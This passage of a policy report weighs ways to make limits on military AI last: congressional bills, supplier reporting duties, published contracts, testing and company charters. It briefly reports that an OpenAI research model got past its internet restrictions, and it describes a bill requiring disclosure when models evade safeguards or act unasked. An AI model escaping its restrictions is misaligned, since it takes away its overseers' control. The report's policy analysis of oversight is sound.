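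European governments have good reasons to want such independence. In March 2025, the United States temporarily stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. In June 2026, American export restrictions led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers. Both disruptions began with US government decisions, but a European defence ministry also has to worry about limits that suppliers set themselves.

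The European Union's purchasing rules reflect this worry. Its €150 billion loan scheme for joint arms purchases, adopted in May 2025, generally requires at least 65% of a product's component costs to come from the EU, a few associated countries or Ukraine. For complex systems, including AI, the supplier must also be free to change the design without restrictions from other countries or their companies. This second rule was probably written with American export controls in mind, but it could also count against a weapon that depends on a model whose American developer limits its use. It does not prevent European companies from setting their own limits.

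Other institutions are removing obstacles to military work. In July 2024 Bavaria, Helsing's home state, banned its universities from adopting "civil clauses", which are pledges by some German universities to do only peaceful research. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Switzerland found that its laws on arms and private security services did not cover Google's cloud work for Israel, part of which Google develops in Zurich. Swissinfo's *Google's business dealings with Israel* reports that the country's economic affairs agency admitted that controls had lagged behind the technology.

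Public protest has had little effect on Helsing, which has no consumer product to boycott. In June 2025 Helsing raised €600 million in a round led by the investment firm of Spotify's founder, Daniel Ek. Several bands took their music off Spotify in protest, which may have embarrassed Ek.

### Why did Microsoft act when others did not?

| Setting | Capable suppliers | State's power over them | Who could expose a breach | Is the customer their own government? |
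|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | At least four frontier developers | Strong, though courts sometimes limit it | Press, staff, courts | Yes |
| China | Several model developers and hundreds of smaller vendors | Very strong, with little protection from courts | Mostly foreign researchers | Yes |
| Israel and American cloud companies | Three large providers | Mainly what the contract gives it | Press and staff, through leaks | No |
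| Europe | Many drone makers, but one developer near the frontier | Considerable, through export licences and public money | Press, staff, courts | Often, or an allied one |

Microsoft cut off Unit 8200 even though Israel could turn to Amazon and Google, so the number of suppliers does not explain its decision. Competition made the decision less effective, and Microsoft had good reason to expect that it would lose business without ending the surveillance.

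A free press mattered more. Microsoft's first review found nothing, and the company acted only after journalists had told it what to look for. Chinese reporters could hardly have published such a story about the PLA, while American and European newspapers can usually print even leaked secrets. But press freedom is not enough by itself. The Guardian also reported on Amazon's cloud, and that report is not known to have led Amazon to cut off any services.

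Having a foreign government as the customer also helped Microsoft enforce its terms. Israel could not blacklist Microsoft across the American economy or restrict its exports. The American government might have pressured Microsoft on Israel's behalf, but no public evidence shows that it did. Google and Amazon were dealing with the same government, but they had accepted its terms in 2021 to win the contract. Microsoft had lost that competition, so it was still free to enforce its own terms.

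## Who should set the limits, and what would make them last?

A limit on military AI is most likely to last if the people it restrains cannot remove it by themselves. An act of Congress best meets that condition, because neither the Pentagon nor a supplier can repeal it. But in mid-November 2026 Congress was still negotiating its first detailed rules for military AI, and the parties to the Anthropic dispute disagree about whether suppliers may set limits in the meantime.

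### The case for leaving it to the government

The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, says "those most accountable to the American people", not "profit-seeking corporations", should set the terms of war. It argues that commanders run a risk if a company can withhold a critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it, even when the company means no harm.

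People who like Anthropic's limits might dislike the next company's. In 2023 Elon Musk said he had refused an emergency request to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to Sevastopol, because he believed Ukraine meant to attack the Russian fleet there. He may have had good reasons, but nobody had elected him to make that decision, and Ukraine had no comparable service to turn to.

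One reply is that Congress is also elected, and it has never voted to let the Pentagon use AI for everything the law doesn't forbid. Voters also cannot judge uses that the Pentagon keeps secret. And Anthropic's limits applied only to Claude, so the Pentagon could switch to other models, as it did within months. The objection to a private veto is much weaker when the supplier has several competitors than when nobody can replace it. Anthropic was briefly irreplaceable on classified networks, which helps explain why the Pentagon reacted so sharply.

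### The case for letting suppliers refuse

Anthropic argues that it knows where its models fail, and its supporters add that no company has to sell its product for every purpose. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026). They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and is consistent with Catholic teaching.

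In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade associations call the affair a dispute over commercial terms. They warn that if an agency can turn such a dispute into a finding of supply chain risk, technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government is worth it.

Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, went further and condemned threats against companies that "balk at demands to perform illegal acts" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). That misdescribes the dispute, which was largely about legal acts.

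Companies in other industries have refused to let governments use their products for some lawful purposes. In 2016 Pfizer tightened its distribution of several medicines so that prisons could not use them in executions. States that wanted to continue executions looked for other suppliers and methods.

But Anthropic's knowledge of its models justifies less than the company claims. An engine maker should tell the air force the temperature at which its engine fails, but the air force decides whether to fly. On surveillance, Anthropic's main objection is moral, so its technical knowledge gives it no special authority. The company could answer that a warning is enough only when the buyer bears the risk, and that the people a faulty weapon would kill or the Pentagon would watch have no part in the contract.

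### The case for trusting neither

Civil liberties groups and the AI Now Institute doubt that either the government or AI companies can be trusted to set the limits, because surveillance law has gaps and suppliers assess the risks of their own products. Companies' promises also have not lasted well, since three large developers dropped or relaxed their bans on military use within about a year.

Democratic Senator Elissa Slotkin said "Congress is behind in putting left and right limits on the use of AI," according to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*. She argues that the quarrel with Anthropic might not have happened if such limits had already been law, as BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports.

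She may be right, but legislation is slow, and anyone who trusts neither companies nor the Pentagon still has to say what should happen before a law passes. Until then, a supplier's limit may be the only one available, even though it is a poor substitute for a law.

OpenAI states its own limits and also asks for legislation on the highest-risk military uses. It says companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) adds that the company does not oversee the government, "nor should it".

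One advantage of this position is that a law would also bind OpenAI's competitors. But in late November Broadband Breakfast was still asking which uses OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate. Supporting unspecified legislation doesn't require a company to give anything up, and until Congress acts, OpenAI's contract permits nearly every lawful use.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Better evidence could settle the argument about how reliable the models are. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes early tests in which Maven's software correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, the software's accuracy fell to 30%. These results are weak evidence about today's frontier models, but they show that reliability can be measured.

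Slotkin's bill, the AI Guardrails Act, would use such measurements. It would ban autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgment, but let the defence secretary waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the weapon's error rate is no higher than a trained person's. It would still matter which errors the Pentagon counted. Two weapons could each be wrong 5% of the time, one because it misses tanks and the other because it attacks buses. A bill from Adam Schiff, another Democrat, would require tests with a realistic number of civilians present, which should reveal the difference.

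The parties also disagree about how well existing rules constrain the Pentagon, and the evidence favours Anthropic. Directive 3000.09 lets a weapon operate by itself once a person has assessed the situation and deployed it, according to a Congressional Research Service analyst quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). On 5 June Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so the Pentagon is responsible for revising the rules that constrain it.

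No evidence could settle who is entitled to decide. If a model passed every test, Amodei's stated reason for the weapons limit would disappear, but his objection to mass surveillance would become more urgent, because a better model would be better at surveillance. And if Congress banned both uses, Anthropic and the Pentagon could still disagree about whether a supplier may add a third limit.

### Six ways to make a limit last

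| Method | Pressure it resists best | Who could still weaken it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in an act of Congress | A defence secretary's change of policy | A later Congress, or officials interpreting vague terms | In draft |
| Reporting duty for large suppliers | A supplier's wish to hide failures | The Pentagon, which would write the regulations | Bill introduced |
| Published contract terms | Quiet concessions | Both parties, by amendment | A few paragraphs, from OpenAI |
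| Independent tests and audits | Optimism from buyer and seller | Whoever pays the testers or controls their access | Pentagon framework due in June 2027 |
| Common terms among suppliers | "Someone else would do it" | Any supplier that breaks ranks | None known |
| Company charter | A sudden ultimatum | Shareholders | No military limit known in any charter |

### Acts of Congress

Congress would set such limits mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets policy for the Pentagon. Congress treats it as a bill it must pass, so provisions that would fail on their own can become law as part of it.

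The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft for fiscal 2027 in June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the AI rules largely follow a bill by Coons and Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and that the Republican majority accepted them. The draft also supports military AI, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Coons and Reed warn in a summary of their bill, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), that moving too slowly could give China and Russia a military advantage.

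The draft would ban three things outright: using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, using autonomous weapons to kill without appropriate human judgment, and certain kinds of domestic surveillance. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. A drone that keeps attacking after an enemy jams its radio link might fail the supervision requirement unless it had another fail-safe.

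In places the draft goes further than the suppliers' own limits. It covers AI that helps with targeting even when a person approves every strike, a use that Anthropic's weapons limit does not cover. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the surveillance ban would stop the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target "individuals in the US". That seems to include immigrants, whom OpenAI's clause may leave out. But the Arms Control Association finds the draft less specific on surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

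#### Vague terms and exceptions

Definitions are a weak point. Tan writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Schiff's bill, the *HALO Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), covers any weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. Amodei's definition requires a weapon to both select and engage targets. A drone that finds its own targets and then waits for permission to fire would count under Schiff's definition but not Amodei's.

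The Coons-Reed bill sorts weapons into two levels (U.S. Senate, 2026). Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to people if they malfunction, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk. Almost anything that carries explosives would be at Level 2, so a system that shoots down missiles would be in the same level as one that targets people.

Exceptions are another problem. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, arms control experts say that workarounds in two of the Democratic bills could weaken those bills. The Senate committee left Slotkin's waiver out of its draft, which makes its ban stronger than hers. But as Basumallik and colleagues note, the draft does not specify what happens to the waiver process already in Directive 3000.09. Under a law passed in 2025, the Pentagon must tell Congress about each such waiver within 30 days of granting it, so Congress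 may not learn of a waiver until after the Pentagon has used the weapon.

None of the bills sets a minimum time for a person to consider a target. Just Security cites a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief that xAI's Grok contributed to Maven's work during the Iran war, when American forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes.

The House version gives the Pentagon more freedom, because it would mostly order the department to rewrite its own policy within a year. But it covers systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That wording would include Maven.

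#### Will any of it pass?

The House passed its version on 22 July, largely along party lines. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the vote as 219 to 206, while Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) gives it as 216 to 212. Senate Democrats had blocked debate eight days earlier over the Iran war and the size of the budget, not over AI. By mid-November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

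The bills expire if Congress does not finish them by 3 January 2027. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then start again, with Reed in line to chair the Senate committee. They could write stricter rules, but they would need Republican votes to override a presidential veto. Greenberg Traurig counted at least 255 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, including allied independents. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 35 Republican representatives and 12 Republican senators. Presidents seldom veto the NDAA, which is a good reason to put the limits there.

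Some Republicans might well support limits on weapons. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an appeal from advocacy groups, cites Vice President J.D. Vance's calls to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands. Protecting suppliers that refuse certain uses of their products is more partisan. In March, Democratic representative Sam Liccardo proposed barring federal agencies from retaliating against companies that limit how customers use their products. The amendment failed along party lines, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026).

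Congress could also restrict the data instead of the AI. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying personal records they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. Whichever model the government used, such a law would close the gap that worries Amodei, though it would not cover data agencies already hold.

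Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after a year or two, so that Congress has to update them as the technology changes. That would avoid obsolete rules, but it would also allow opponents to let the limits lapse by doing nothing.

Meanwhile, without waiting for Congress, the Pentagon has set near-term deadlines for building an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed in the autumn (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). By the time a law takes effect, the command may have weapons and practices that the law would have to change.

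### Making suppliers report their failures

In October Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would place duties on suppliers rather than on the Pentagon. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, as described in Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. They would have to:

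- describe their security, including who has access to the model's weights
- disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked
- report serious incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours
- report material flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that they are material
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate

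The bill would help most with development commitments. When an OpenAI research model got past its internet restrictions in September 2026, the company decided for itself what to tell the public. The bill would probably have required OpenAI to tell the Pentagon within a week.

The bill would not create or strengthen limits on use, since it does not restrict the Pentagon or require it to share the reports with the public. Whether it covers OpenAI's 2025 agreement may depend on which figure counts, because the agreement's ceiling is well above the threshold and the money committed by March 2026 is far below it. The Pentagon would settle many such details in regulations due 180 days after the bill became law. Like the NDAA drafts, the bill expires in January unless Congress passes it first.

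### Published contracts

If the Pentagon published its AI contracts, anyone could compare a company's promises with its obligations. A supplier could not advertise a red line while signing a weaker term, and its competitors would know what terms they could ask for. But publication would not reveal a breach, and some clauses may describe secret operations.

The November elections make more disclosure likely. Elizabeth Warren could only ask for the contracts, but Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena them from January. Adam Smith, who is in line to lead the House Armed Services Committee, lists "examining contracts and other financial support awarded to private companies" among his plans. Committees may have to read some documents in secret, but they could still say publicly whether a company's description of its contract is true.

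### Tests and audits

Independent testers could assess whether a system is reliable without depending on the supplier, which wants to sell it, or the officials who chose it. The Pentagon already has a testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and the Senate draft would have it test autonomous weapons and targeting AI in realistic conditions. But the administration's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. With a third of its money, the office could not do its existing work properly, let alone test a fast-changing technology like AI.

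The law passed in 2025 also requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" means at least 500 users a year. That definition would cover a popular tool for writing memos but not a model that helps 200 analysts choose targets.

Audits of actual use are rarer than tests. OpenAI has promised $5 million over a year in training, technical support and credits for its own products to help government oversight bodies examine AI-assisted decisions. It says these bodies would control the evidence and findings, and that the tools would work with other companies' models where feasible. This could help, because a few inspectors cannot read millions of records by hand. But inspectors who depend on a supplier's free software have a conflict of interest if they need to investigate that supplier, so Congress should pay for the tools instead.

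### Common terms

Suppliers could protect their limits from competition by all insisting on the same ones. The earlier substitution figures showed that a refusal by one of eight suppliers seldom stops a buyer, while a joint refusal would stop one. But a joint refusal is also the kind of agreement that is most suspect under competition law.

American courts have allowed some boycotts with political aims. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who had refused to buy from white-owned shops until they got equal treatment. When the court ruled against the lawyers who had jointly demanded higher pay, it distinguished their case from *Claiborne* because they stood to profit. AI companies would say they gain nothing by refusing surveillance work. A prosecutor could answer that they are competitors agreeing on the terms of sale,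 and that common terms protect each of them from losing a contract to another.

The companies have legally safer options. Each can publish its terms and copy a competitor's, which is generally legal as long as they have not agreed to do so. They can also lobby together, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that jointly asking for a law does not break competition law. Jointly requesting a ban on AI surveillance would be much safer than jointly refusing to supply it, and a ban would also bind companies that had not joined the request.

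A third option is Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies that join a "voluntary agreement" a defence against competition lawsuits. The government has to sponsor the agreement, so this might work for a slowdown that the White House wanted but will not work for limits that the Pentagon opposes.

### Company charters

A company can change its usage policy in an afternoon, but its certificate of incorporation, or charter, is much harder to amend. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, an amendment normally needs approval from the board and from shareholders with a majority of the votes. Hegseth gave Amodei three days, so if the weapons limit had been in Anthropic's charter, Amodei could truthfully have said that he had no power to give way by Friday. The Pentagon could still have blacklisted the company, but it would have had less reason to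 expect threats to work.

No frontier developer is known to have done this. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted a more general structure, the public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. That duty protects directors who turn down a profitable contract, but it rarely requires them to do so. A director could also argue that supplying the armed forces is itself a public benefit.

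Both companies also give some power to people who do not represent investors. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's business. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose a majority of that company's directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent.

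These structures do more to determine who makes a decision than to preserve any particular promise. OpenAI deleted its ban on military uses in 2024, while a non-profit controlled it. A specific clause in the charter would be more binding, but it would be hard to correct if the company had drafted it badly or if, as Amodei expects, models became reliable enough for the weapons it forbade. Anthropic would also find such a clause harder to adopt after going public, because it would need the votes of investors who bought shares for the profits.
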